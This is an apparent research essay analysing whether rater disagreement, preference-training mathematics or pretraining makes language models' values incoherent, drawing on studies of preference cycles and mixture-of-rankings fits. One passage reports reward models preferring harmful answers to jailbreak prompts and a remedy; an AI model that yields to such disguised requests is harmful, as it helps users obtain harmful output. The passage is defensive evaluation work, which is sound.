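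### What raters disagree about

Most preference datasets publish one combined verdict per pair, which hides disagreement. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual ratings behind two of these datasets. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer in about 12,000 pairs. Raters preferred opposite answers on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. Strong preferences on both sides were less common, at 11% and 15% respectively.

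Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the disputed pairs to work out what people were disagreeing about. The disagreement over a pair could have more than one cause.

| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |

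They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than simple noise, which goes further than their evidence. A difference in length gives people a reason to choose differently, but the same person might want the long answer today and the short one tomorrow. Noise alone can also produce a lot of apparent disagreement. If four raters have identical preferences and each errs 16% of the time, at least one will disagree with the others on about half of all pairs. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that raters who went back and forth at least twice between the two answers were more likely to disagree with others, which suggests that some disagreement comes from individuals who can't decide.

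To settle the question, researchers would need repeated ratings from identifiable people. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) note in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that HelpSteer2 has no rater IDs. They estimated an average reliability of about 0.65, where 1 is perfect, for the 227 raters in MultiPref. But their method assumes that each pair of responses has one correct verdict, so it would also give a low score to someone with unusual but perfectly stable tastes.

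Making people choose can exaggerate disagreement too. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians marked each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each of 107 prompts. At least two answers had majority support on 79% of the prompts, which Chua and colleagues take as a sign that several cultural or practical perspectives are valid at once. However, the participants accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would have produced the same result on about 80% of prompts. The 79% therefore mostly reflects that people found most of the answers acceptable. Two people who are happy with both answers can still seem to disagree if each has to pick one. Similarly, the annotators in *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) had an agreement score of 0.84 on whether an answer was acceptable but only 0.72 on which of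 two was better.

Agreement can be much lower on personal subjects. In *AttuneBench* (2026), which tests emotional intelligence in conversations, three raters agreed on the better reply only 57.6% of the time on average, and one pair agreed no more often than expected by chance. They may have wanted different things from a sympathetic reply or found the replies hard to tell apart.

Even when disagreement between raters is stable, it may not be about values. One HelpSteer2 user asked a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer introduced itself as a server, and the other displayed a command prompt, as a real server would. Two raters who want the same thing from an assistant could still disagree about what this user meant, and a clearer request would probably settle the dispute. Clearer wording would not settle a dispute over a MultiPref question about acceptable ways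 to physically discipline a pet, where one answer rejects the practice and the other suggests methods. These two kinds of disagreement are not always so easy to separate, because people from different groups may read the same ambiguous text in systematically different ways, as *Beyond Consensus* (2026) notes.

The pet question is closer to the kind of disagreement that could explain incoherent values, but raters in these datasets more typically disagree about length and format. Those disagreements could perhaps teach a model to be inconsistent about when to use bullet points, but it is much less clear how they would produce the preference cycle among the athlete, the executive and the old woman.

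## Can rater disagreement make a trained model incoherent?

Raters often contradict each other and themselves, but standard preference training first turns their verdicts into scores, which always put the answers to a prompt in a consistent order. Whether any incoherence remains depends on the kind of disagreement and on which raters see which prompts.

### Random errors weaken a preference

Suppose 90% of verdicts would favor answer 1 over answer 2 if raters made no mistakes, but raters record the opposite of what they prefer 20% of the time. That error rate is realistic, since it would explain why the people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated only 68% of their choices. Answer 1 then wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the verdicts. The gap between the two Bradley-Terry scores falls from ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 to ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05, so the reward model still ranks answer 1 higher,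 but by less than half as much.

More generally, if a share p of error-free verdicts would favor an answer and raters err at a rate e, the share p′ that they actually record is given by

$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If raters err 20% of the time, every preference is 60% as far from an even split as it would be without errors. Errors can reverse a preference only if raters are wrong more than half the time.

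With a limited number of verdicts, though, the majority can pick the wrong answer when the preference is close. Suppose 55% of error-free verdicts would favor answer 1, and the errors reduce that to 53%. The chance that a majority of 101 raters picks the wrong answer rises from about 16% to about 27%. Even then, the reward model learns a wrong order rather than a cycle.

### Stable disagreement disappears into one ranking

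Now suppose that 100 raters never make mistakes but want different things from the answers A, B and C.

| Number of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | B | C | A |
| 25 | C | A | B |

A beats B by 65 votes to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. Every rater is consistent, but the majority preferences form what social scientists call a Condorcet cycle.

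A reward model trained on these verdicts cannot reproduce the cycle, so it must rank the answers in some order. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that if the data cover all pairs equally, Bradley-Terry scores rank the answers by *Borda count*, the average share of verdicts that an answer wins against the others. B wins 35% against A and 75% against C, for an average of 55%. A averages 52.5% and C averages 42.5%, so the reward model ranks B first, A second and C third.

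This ranking contradicts two of the three majorities, since 65 raters prefer A to B and 60 prefer C to A. The order A, B, C would have contradicted only one. The fitted scores are also close together, at about 0.13 for B, 0.07 for A and -0.20 for C, even though the raters have firm opinions. These scores imply that 52% of raters prefer B to A, when only 35% do.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* estimates that about 6% of the possible ways to divide people among the six rankings of three answers give a cyclic majority. If raters rank answers at random, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% as the number of answers grows. The proof also covers raters who tend to favor some answers, provided that no answer is too strongly favored over the rest. Real answers often differ a lot in quality in ways that many people agree on, so cycles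 are probably less common in practice than the theorem suggests.

If majority preferences contain no cycle, some set of scores matches all of them, but Bradley-Terry training may not find it. Suppose 60 raters rank the answers A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by 60 to 40. But everyone prefers B to C, so B's average win rate against the other two answers is 70%, compared with 60% for A, and B gets the highest score. An answer that divides people can be scored too low in the same way. In a simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, some options had either a very high value or none, depending on a hidden factor. Standard training gave them low scores even though their average value was high.

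These are failures to represent the raters, but they aren't incoherence, because the reward model still learns a single ranking and preference training pushes the chat model toward it.

The cycle can survive training if developers don't use scores. In *Nash learning from human feedback*, a method from Google DeepMind, a model estimates how often people would prefer one answer to another, and two copies of a chat model compete to produce the preferred answer. With the 100 raters above, every answer loses to another, so the best strategy is to give A 50% of the time, C 30% and B 20%. Someone who asked the same question in several conversations would get different answers because the raters disagreed. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* presents this variety as an advantage because it preserves minority preferences. That seems right when someone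 asks what to cook, but less so when they ask whether to report a friend to the police.

### Ties preserve the starting model's tendencies

Preference training pulls a model toward high-scoring answers while holding it close to its starting point, usually the model that came out of supervised fine-tuning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, give the result of doing this perfectly:

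$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y to prompt x, π_start is the same probability for the starting model, and r is the score. The number β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the starting model, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. DPO is designed to produce the same result, so the formula applies to both methods.

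For two answers to the same prompt, training multiplies the starting model's odds by exp((r₁ − r₂)/β). If the scores r₁ and r₂ are equal, this factor is 1 and the odds don't change.

Suppose a user asks whether to help a roommate, and the starting model recommends helping 70% of the time under one wording and 30% of the time under another. Let β be 1, and suppose the reward model gives the two recommendations the same scores under both wordings. The trained model then behaves as follows:

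| Raters' verdicts | Score gap | Recommends helping, first wording | Recommends helping, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% favor helping | 2.20 | 95% | 79% |
| The same, but 20% of verdicts flipped | 1.05 | 87% | 55% |
| Evenly split | 0 | 70% | 30% |

When the raters largely agree, the model recommends helping under both wordings. When they make random errors, it still favors helping under both, but only slightly under the second. When they are evenly split, the model gives opposite advice depending on the wording. The disagreement did not create this contradiction, but the split ratings provided no signal for correcting it during training.

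However, one rater who is indifferent between the answers would also produce a tie. A single rater with a firm opinion would break it, and so would a firm rule from the developer, but this would mean ignoring everyone who disagrees.

The size of β also matters. When β is 0.1, even the reduced gap of 1.05 multiplies the odds by more than 30,000, so random errors make almost no difference to the result. An exact tie still leaves the odds unchanged. However, the formula describes perfect training. A real training run may stop well short of that, which would leave more of the starting model's tendencies in place.

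### Each pair in a new prompt

Scores rule out cycles only among answers to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted verdicts nor the trained model, even if the amount differs from prompt to prompt. Training therefore does not determine how the scores of answers to different prompts compare.

Tests for preference cycles put each pair of options in a separate prompt. When researchers ask a model about the athlete and the executive, then the executive and the old woman, then the old woman and the athlete, the reward model gives six scores, one for each of the two possible replies to each question. Either reply to a question can score higher, regardless of the scores for the other two questions, so the Bradley-Terry formula allows the higher-scoring replies to form a cycle.

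This makes the Condorcet cycle possible again. Suppose the developer asks the same 100 raters three separate questions: A or B, B or C, and C or A. The reward model can learn a gap of 0.62 in favor of A over B, 1.10 in favor of B over C, and 0.41 in favor of C over A. If the starting model has no preference and β is 1, the trained model will make these choices 65%, 75% and 60% of the time, respectively. At a β of 0.1, it will make each of them at least 98% of the time. The trained model is incoherent even though every rater is consistent and training on any single rater's answers would have produced a coherent model.

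Random errors can also produce cycles. If a rater with the ranking A, B, C compares each pair once and errs 20% of the time, the verdicts form a cycle 16% of the time. With a majority vote of nine such raters on each pair, the figure falls to about 2%. Adding raters therefore helps when cycles come from random errors, but it can make them more likely when raters have different rankings.

The example assumes that the reward model learns each question separately, which would require training data full of forced choices between the same few options. In practice, raters usually compare whole answers to ordinary requests, and they often seem to disagree about length. A reward model also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so what it learns from one question about an old woman affects its scores on others. This should push it toward a general ranking, although the formula does not require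 one. Mazeika and colleagues found cycle rates below 1% in large models, which suggests that something usually makes choices consistent across prompts.

### When different raters see different prompts

Disagreement among raters can also make a model's preferences depend on the prompt, if the prompt predicts who rated it. Suppose that half the raters prefer blunt advice to gentle advice 80% of the time, and the other half prefer it only 20% of the time. If both halves rate every kind of prompt, blunt advice is preferred in 50% of comparisons, and the reward model scores the two equally. Now suppose the first half rates only formally worded prompts and the second half only casual ones. The reward model then scores blunt advice 1.39 higher than gentle advice on formal prompts, and 1.39 lower on casual ones. With a neutral starting model and a β of 1, the trained model gives blunt advice 80%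 of the time to people who write formally and 20% of the time to people who write casually.

The raters and their opinions are the same in both cases, and only the assignment of prompts to raters has changed. Collecting more ratings under the same assignment would only make the model more confident in the difference. A developer could easily create this pattern by accident, such as by hiring one company to rate medical questions and another to rate questions about relationships. Assigning prompts to raters at random would prevent it.

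Siththaranjan and colleagues use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a verdict but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater followed. They studied the effect of instructions in a dataset from Anthropic, where raters chose the more helpful answer in one part and the less harmful answer in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer.

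| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness verdicts | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness verdicts | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined reward model gave the harmful answer a higher score on a quarter of the jailbreaks. A chat model trained on those scores would be prompt-dependent if it refused a plain request but granted the same request in disguise. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested only the reward models, so they did not show that this happens. The result also does not depend on having many raters, because one person who followed both sets of instructions could have produced the same mixture.

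They also tried a remedy that does not require knowing which instructions applied. Their modified reward model estimates a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score, and the range tends to be wide where the two standards conflict. When they judged answers by the bottom of the range, the share of jailbreaks in which one version preferred the harmful answer fell from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

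Even one rater's standards may depend on circumstances. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful or distressing work changes what raters reward. People who work under the same conditions may shift in the same direction, and if they also rate the same topics, a reward model would learn the shift as if it were a fact about the topic. This is a hypothesis, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk did not measure any such effect.

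### Experiments on labels and raters

Several experiments have changed the labels, the raters or the reward model and then examined the trained model. None of the four below measured whether the model's values were coherent, though one measured coherence in judgments about summaries and search results.

In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) took about 14,800 human comparisons between summaries and flipped 10% of the verdicts at random. To make a cleaned version of the flipped data, they ranked the summaries of each text by wins and losses and replaced the verdicts with the ones the ranking implied. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model, to give the verdicts in each dataset. They then took summaries five at a time and counted the groups in which the model's choices contained no cycles. Random choices would contain no cycles in about 12% of groups.

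| Model | Groups of five summaries without a cycle | Same verdict when the order is swapped | Agreement with human verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1% | 70.2% | 64.3% |
| Trained on flipped verdicts | 91.9% | 88.4% | 70.3% |
| Trained on cleaned verdicts | 95.4% | 91.2% | 70.1% |

Training on noisy verdicts made the model more coherent. Each comparison was a separate prompt, so the model could have learned the contradictions among the flipped verdicts. Instead, it seems to have learned a general idea of what makes a good summary, as one would expect if the errors mostly average out.

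Cleaning the verdicts helped a little more. The cleaned dataset was twice as large, but when Liu and colleagues compared datasets of equal size, the share of groups without a cycle still rose from 92.4% to 96.3%. The untrained model's score differed by almost as much between the two comparisons (81.1% in the first and 84.7% in this one), but cleaning also helped in an experiment on search results, so the benefit is probably real. It is less clear how much harm the flipped verdicts did, because Liu and colleagues do not report results for a model trained on the original verdicts.

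They suggest that contradictory labels contribute to incoherence in trained models, and their results are compatible with a small effect. But they flipped verdicts at random, which imitates rater noise. The experiment did not test stable disagreement, which is the source of both the Condorcet cycle and the split between formal and casual prompts.

Inconsistency can also arise after the raters have finished. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, gave reward models pairs of similar prompts that need different answers, such as "What does RAM stand for in computing?" and the same question about ROM. Given one of the prompts, the reward models scored the right answer above the other prompt's answer only 53.6% of the time on average, barely better than chance. A majority vote among three of the researchers picked the right answer 82.8%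 of the time. Since people found these distinctions fairly easy, the failure probably comes more from how the reward models learned than from confusion among raters.

In a second test, Shen and colleagues checked whether the reward models scored an answer higher with its own prompt than with a different prompt. They did so 49.4% of the time, but this shows little, because training does not determine how scores compare between prompts.

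Shen and colleagues then trained one chatbot with a standard reward model and another with a reward model trained on contrasting prompts. Human judges preferred the second chatbot's answers 42.2% of the time and the first's 31.1% of the time, and were otherwise unsure. The second chatbot's answers were more useful but not noticeably more factual. This shows that defects in a reward model can affect the chatbot trained with it, but Shen and colleagues did not set out to vary the raters' verdicts. They also tested whether reward models detect a change of meaning, which is not a test of prompt dependence.

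In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender, then trained seven models on the ratings of different groups. All the groups rated prompts from the same pool, so differences in topic could not explain differences between the models. Models trained on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic answers than models trained on men's, and models trained on liberals' ratings showed slightly more emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives'. Stable differences between raters can therefore carry over into the trained model, but a model that leans toward one group's standards may still apply them consistently.

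Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement among raters, who gave different scores to the same answer about 85% of the time. Training on all the ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242 on the study's measure, compared with 0.158 for training on the majority's rating and 0.039 for training only on answers that everyone rated the same. One would expect the opposite order if disagreement simply confused models. Keeping every rating works better partly because it gives about three times as many training examples as keeping one per answer, while requiring unanimity discards most of the data. But averaging the ratings into one score per answer worked almost as well as keeping them all, so the minority's ratings seem to contain useful information. Ali and colleagues measured only toxicity and emotional awareness, so we don't know whether the minority's ratings also make a model contradict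 itself.

Huang and colleagues, by contrast, treated disagreement as a problem to reduce. Their method estimates how reliable each rater is, infers the most likely correct verdict and gives contested pairs less weight in training. They measured a Llama model's win rate, the share of its answers that an automated judge preferred to a reference model's. With DPO training on MultiPref, the method raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%. Most other comparisons also improved, but a few got slightly worse. The largest gains came with SimPO, a relative of DPO. Ordinary SimPO training on HelpSteer2 cut Llama's win rate on another set of requests from 31.6% to 12.3%, while training with the new method left it at 25.6%. Contested labels can evidently make answers much worse with some training methods, but win rates don't measure whether the answers contradict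 one another.

The method might even leave some contradictions in place. It classified 29% of the MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under a simple vote, and Huang and colleagues removed ties before training. If a moral question is removed because raters are divided over it, the model doesn't learn an answer from it. Unless the model learns one from other examples, it will keep the tendencies it started with, including any tendency to answer differently when the wording changes.

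## Are preference cycles noise, or several rankings mixed together?

Preference cycles can come from random errors or from combining the different rankings of raters who are each consistent. These two causes should leave different patterns in a model's choices. If you ask a model the same question many times, you can estimate how often it prefers each option and check whether one ranking plus random error could produce those frequencies.

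Suppose a model has a single ranking, and the appeal of every option varies by the same random amount from one choice to the next. The further apart two options are, the more reliably the model should choose the better one. *Strong stochastic transitivity* makes this exact. If the model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then

$$p(A,C) \geq \max\{p(A,B),\ p(B,C)\}$$

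where p(A, C) is the probability that it chooses A over C. Bradley-Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, give 73% for A over B, 73% for B over C and 88% for A over C.

A mixture of rankings can break this rule. Suppose 60% of a model's answers follow the ranking A, B, C and 40% follow C, A, B. A is above B in both rankings, so A always beats B. But A beats C only 60% of the time, 40 percentage points short of the 100% the rule requires. Most answers to each question still follow the order A, B, C, so this isn't a preference cycle.

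Mixtures of rankings can produce cycles too, but only weak ones. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so in any mixture the probabilities of the three preferences add up to at most 2. If a model chooses A over B 95% of the time and B over C 95% of the time, a mixture of rankings can make it choose C over A at most 10% of the time.

### Testing for a single ranking

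Chawla and colleagues tested seven open models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, on four tasks. The models had to choose the person to sacrifice to a runaway car, the funnier joke, the US city with more people or the isotope with the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and each model compared all 1,225 pairs repeatedly, in both orders and with four versions of the prompt. Each option had a randomly chosen letter as its label.

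To estimate how large the shortfalls would be with a single ranking, the researchers scored each item by its average win rate and fitted a curve that converts the gap between two scores into a probability of winning. The curve could have any shape that never fell as the gap widened, so the test did not depend on the Bradley-Terry formula. They simulated 1,000 sets of choices from this curve, and for nearly every model and task the real choices had larger shortfalls than the simulated ones. This also held when they analyzed each combination of wording and order separately.

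Some of these differences are too small to matter. The typical excess over the simulations was 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, compared with 0.09 for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas.

Combining both orders cancels out a general tendency to pick the first option, and analyzing each wording separately rules out differences between prompts as an explanation. The labels could still bias the results. In the published procedure, the researchers draw two letters for each pair of items and keep them for every wording and order. If a model favors the letter A over Q, one item gets an advantage in that pair but not in others, and repeating the question doesn't remove it. Chawla and colleagues describe a check for this but did not run it.

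The test assumes that all options are equally noisy, so it rejects only the claim that there is one ranking with equal noise. A Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome its own spread, can break the rule with a single ranking, because a better outcome with a wider spread can win less often against the same alternative than a worse one.

Economists face the same question about human choices. In *Is Complexity the Problem?*, Si (2026) discusses an experiment in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks only 61% of the time. The last figure may be low because chocolate is hard to compare with fruit, or because some people prefer chocolate and others prefer fruit. Other patterns would distinguish these explanations. If the three figures were 90%, 90% and 60%, differences in taste alone could not explain them.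 If people chose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time, three equal groups with different rankings could explain the pattern, but a single ranking could not, however hard the comparisons were. Si found that differences in taste explained two sets of human choices well. Chawla and colleagues did not test whether a single ranking with some harder comparisons could explain their models' choices.

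### Counting the rankings

Instead, they fitted a mixture of up to five rankings. In their model, the probability of choosing item i over item j is

$$p_{ij} = \sum_{k} \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})\right]$$

where π_k is the share of answers that follow ranking k, and θ_ik is the score of item i in that ranking. With probability α_k the language model picks at random, and otherwise it follows the Bradley-Terry formula.

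They summarize the result as an effective number of rankings, $\exp(-\sum_k \pi_k \ln \pi_k)$. This is 1 if one ranking accounts for all the answers, 1.96 if two rankings split them 60/40, and 5 if five rankings have equal shares.

| | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
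| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| People | 2.57 | | | |

The asterisks mark four fits that did not converge properly, so those figures are unreliable. The figure of 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B also calls for caution because the maximum is 5. The fit used all five available rankings almost equally, which could happen if there were more than five rankings or if the choices didn't come from distinct rankings at all. In Chawla and colleagues' tests on simulated data, the method recovered the scores less accurately with five rankings and failed when random choices dominated.

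Answers from all the wordings and orders were combined before the mixture was fitted. If a model ranked jokes one way when told to act as a comedian and another way without that instruction, the fitted mixture could contain two rankings even though the model used only one with each prompt.

The number of rankings also does not track how badly a model breaks the rule. On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B needed one ranking and GPT-OSS 20B nearly four, but Gemma's typical excess shortfall was larger (0.033 compared with 0.026). OLMo 3 7B also needed only one ranking on half-lives, where its excess was 0.077. Something other than a mixture must explain these shortfalls. Firm cycles could, because no mixture can reproduce them.

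The best evidence for the mixture is that it predicts choices between pairs the researchers held back. It did at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and half-lives. The gains were small or absent on jokes and city populations, even though most of those fits included more than one ranking. The researchers compared the mixture only with a single ranking in which all options are equally noisy, so its success could partly reflect its greater flexibility.

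### The human comparison

The human figure of 2.57 comes from votes in the original Moral Machine experiment. The main ranking, with 59% of the weight, favors children and pregnant women. A second, with 26%, favors doctors and executives over them, and a third, with 15%, is harder to characterize. These votes came from many people, so the figure doesn't show that any one person has several rankings.

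If models simply absorbed a population's moral disagreements, we might expect them to have rankings like these. Gemma 4 31B's only ranking resembles the main human one, with a correlation of 0.68. But neither of Gemma 3 12B's two main rankings matches the human rankings that protect the vulnerable or people of high status. Describing DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices apparently takes more rankings than describing those of an entire crowd of voters, which is hard to explain if each ranking is a moral outlook the model learned from a group of people. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the voters in the Moral Machine experiment were not the models' raters.

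### Do other models' choices fit a mixture?

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether *any* mixture of consistent rankings could explain moral choices. They asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, such as a boy setting traps to kill stray cats or a professor giving a student a bad grade out of dislike. Each set of questions compared violations of seven moral principles. Each model answered 12 sets, which covered six levels of severity in both orders. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so there was no sampling error.

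Only 13 of the 60 sets fitted a mixture of rankings, while 36 fitted a single ranking in the weak sense that the higher-ranked wrong in each pair won at least half the time. This standard allows weak preferences, but random choices would rarely meet it, because only 0.24% of the possible patterns of firm choices among seven options are consistent with a single ranking.

Chawla and colleagues' mixture is a special case of those Wasson and colleagues tested, so it could not exactly reproduce the other 47 sets, though it might come close. The test does not allow for small deviations, and each set presented the options in only one order, so a tendency to pick the first option could make a set fail. The models also answered without reasoning first.

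When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models fitted both a mixture and a single ranking, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not fitted a mixture on any individual set. They call this an artifact of averaging. Averaging the two orders is a reasonable way to cancel order effects, but averaging across sets of different wrongs can create a pattern that the model doesn't show on any one set. Chawla and colleagues compared the same items throughout, so their results are less likely to have this problem, although they did average over wordings.

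Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober found more support for mixtures in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025). They had ten Llama models choose between gambles, and a mixture of rankings usually described the choices best, even for the base models, which no rater had influenced. However, they combined choices from both orders of presentation, so a model that always picked the first gamble would choose each gamble in a pair half the time. An equal mixture of all possible rankings would produce the same result, so a good fit does not show that the model has any rankings.

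On some tasks, a single ranking seems to be enough to explain a model's preferences. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six models judge which of two school texts was easier to understand or which of two student essays was better. They counted a preference only if the model gave the same verdict in both orders, and they found essentially no cycles. Most of the verdicts that changed with the order involved texts of similar quality. GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict on 66% of the closest quarter of school-text pairs and 96% of the most distant quarter. It may be easier to rank texts by readability on a single scale than to rank the people in the Moral Machine, who differ in age, sex, profession and whether they are crossing legally.

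In *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), three models compared people who needed housing or emergency care. The share of triads that formed cycles stayed about the same as the number of people grew, whereas it would fall in a Bradley-Terry model with equally spaced scores. This difference isn't evidence against a single ranking, because Pokharel and colleagues sampled the smaller groups at random from the larger ones, which keeps the expected share constant whatever produced the choices.

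### Several rankings of city populations

The results on city populations are the clearest reason not to treat every extra ranking as a set of values. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but it is third in two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's rankings and 41st in the model's main ranking. Qwen 2.5 14B is similarly inconsistent about Louisville. Disagreement among raters about values cannot explain this, since the correct ranking doesn't depend on anyone's values.

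On the factual tasks, the seven models averaged about 2.3 effective rankings for city populations and 2.4 for half-lives, compared with 2.0 for jokes and 2.8 for the moral dilemmas. Chawla and colleagues interpret the extra rankings as confusion about particular items on the factual tasks and as different systems of value on the others. That may be right, but their method gives the same kind of result in both cases, so a model might be confused about executives in much the same way as it is about Denver.

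Such confusion can arise when a model relies on shortcuts. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models for figures such as the populations of cities and the lengths of rivers, then asked which of two items was larger. The models' answers often contradicted their own figures. The order of the items had the most influence, but each item's fame and any association between its name and words like "longest" also affected the answers. Larger models relied more on their own figures, and reasoning before answering made all the models more consistent. The effect of fame plausibly comes from pretraining, since *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) links models' judgments of popularity to their pretraining data.

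Similar shortcuts could affect moral choices, where we can't detect them by checking answers against correct figures. If a model sometimes responds to a person's profession and sometimes to their age, its choices will look like a mixture of rankings even if no group of people holds those rankings as values.

### What the rankings say about raters

Chawla and colleagues call a model a "parliament of thoughts". Their experiment can't show whether those thoughts came from raters or from pretraining, because all seven models had been through post-training and the experiment did not vary the raters.

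The rankings may not even be distinct. Suppose one person's craving for chocolate varies from day to day, raising or lowering the appeal of KitKat and M&M's together. KitKat will beat M&M's fairly reliably, while both will sometimes beat fruit and sometimes lose to it. This is *correlated noise* around one average ranking, but it can look like a mixture of a chocolate lover and a fruit lover. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell the two apart. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a statistical review, describes how allowing for dependence between comparisons can accommodate systematic cycles while still producing one overall ranking.

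The case for the rater explanation would be stronger if the rankings in a model matched those of the people who rated its training data, and changed when different people rated the data. Chawla and colleagues don't yet have independent evidence that the rankings they found correspond to anything inside the models. They propose looking for it in the models' written reasoning and internal activity.

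## Is the incoherence there before any human feedback?

If raters make a model incoherent, its base model, which no rater has influenced, should contradict itself less than the finished model does. If pretraining is the source, the base model should already show the contradictions.

There is good reason to expect some incoherence before any human feedback, because a model in pretraining learns to predict what different writers will say, and writers disagree. Suppose 70% of people who write formally about a moral question approve of something, compared with 30% of people who write casually. The model predicts best if it learns both rates and uses the style of the text to choose between them. If you then ask it the question in both styles, it will tend to approve in the formal one and disapprove in the casual one. A reward model can learn the same kind of pattern by accident when different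 raters see different prompts. In pretraining the pattern is unavoidable, because nobody assigns topics and styles to writers at random. It is also what the model should learn there, since its task is to imitate the writers whether or not they agree.

This explains how pretraining could produce contradictions, but not whether they survive post-training or whether raters add more.

### One model before and after post-training

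The ladder study by Ajayi and colleagues checks whether a better version of an outcome ever does worse against a fixed alternative. Its only base model, GLM-4.5, passed on 10.1% of curves, compared with 79.5% for the post-trained version without reasoning. At face value, post-training removed most of the incoherence, which is the opposite of what we would expect if disagreement among raters caused it.

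However, the researchers measured the two versions differently. The post-trained model had to answer "A" or "B". For the base model, they used log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to give each letter. They don't explain in detail how they turned these into win rates, but if they used the probabilities directly, the test was much harder for the base model.

Suppose the base model's win rates along a ladder are 0.510, 0.522, 0.521, 0.540, 0.553, 0.561 and 0.570. The curve fails because the third figure is 0.001 lower than the second. It passes if you round each figure to the nearest 0.05, the smallest difference that 20 trials can show. A post-trained model that nearly always gives the same answer might have win rates of 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1. This curve has four ties, which count as passes, whereas exact probabilities almost never tie.

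Other results suggest that tiny reversals account for much of the gap. The win rate rose detectably in 87.4% of the base model's curves, compared with 79.1% of the post-trained version's. The base model's curves were also slightly closer, on average, to a curve that never changes direction. In an appendix, Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the base model has a strong trend in the wrong direction, but that can't be right if 87.4% of its curves rise. Even a pass rate of 10.1% is far above chance, because seven different win rates in random order would pass only once in 5,040 tries.

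One result does favor the post-trained version. Ajayi and colleagues tested their fitted model of the choices on pairs of held-back trials, one that the ladder statement won and one that it lost. The fitted model gave the ladder statement a higher probability of winning in the trial it won 94.2% of the time for the post-trained version and 79.4% of the time for the base model. But weak preferences are harder to predict than strong ones, even if they are perfectly consistent. For example, nobody can predict a model's individual choices well if it chooses one option 55% of the time and another 60% of the time.

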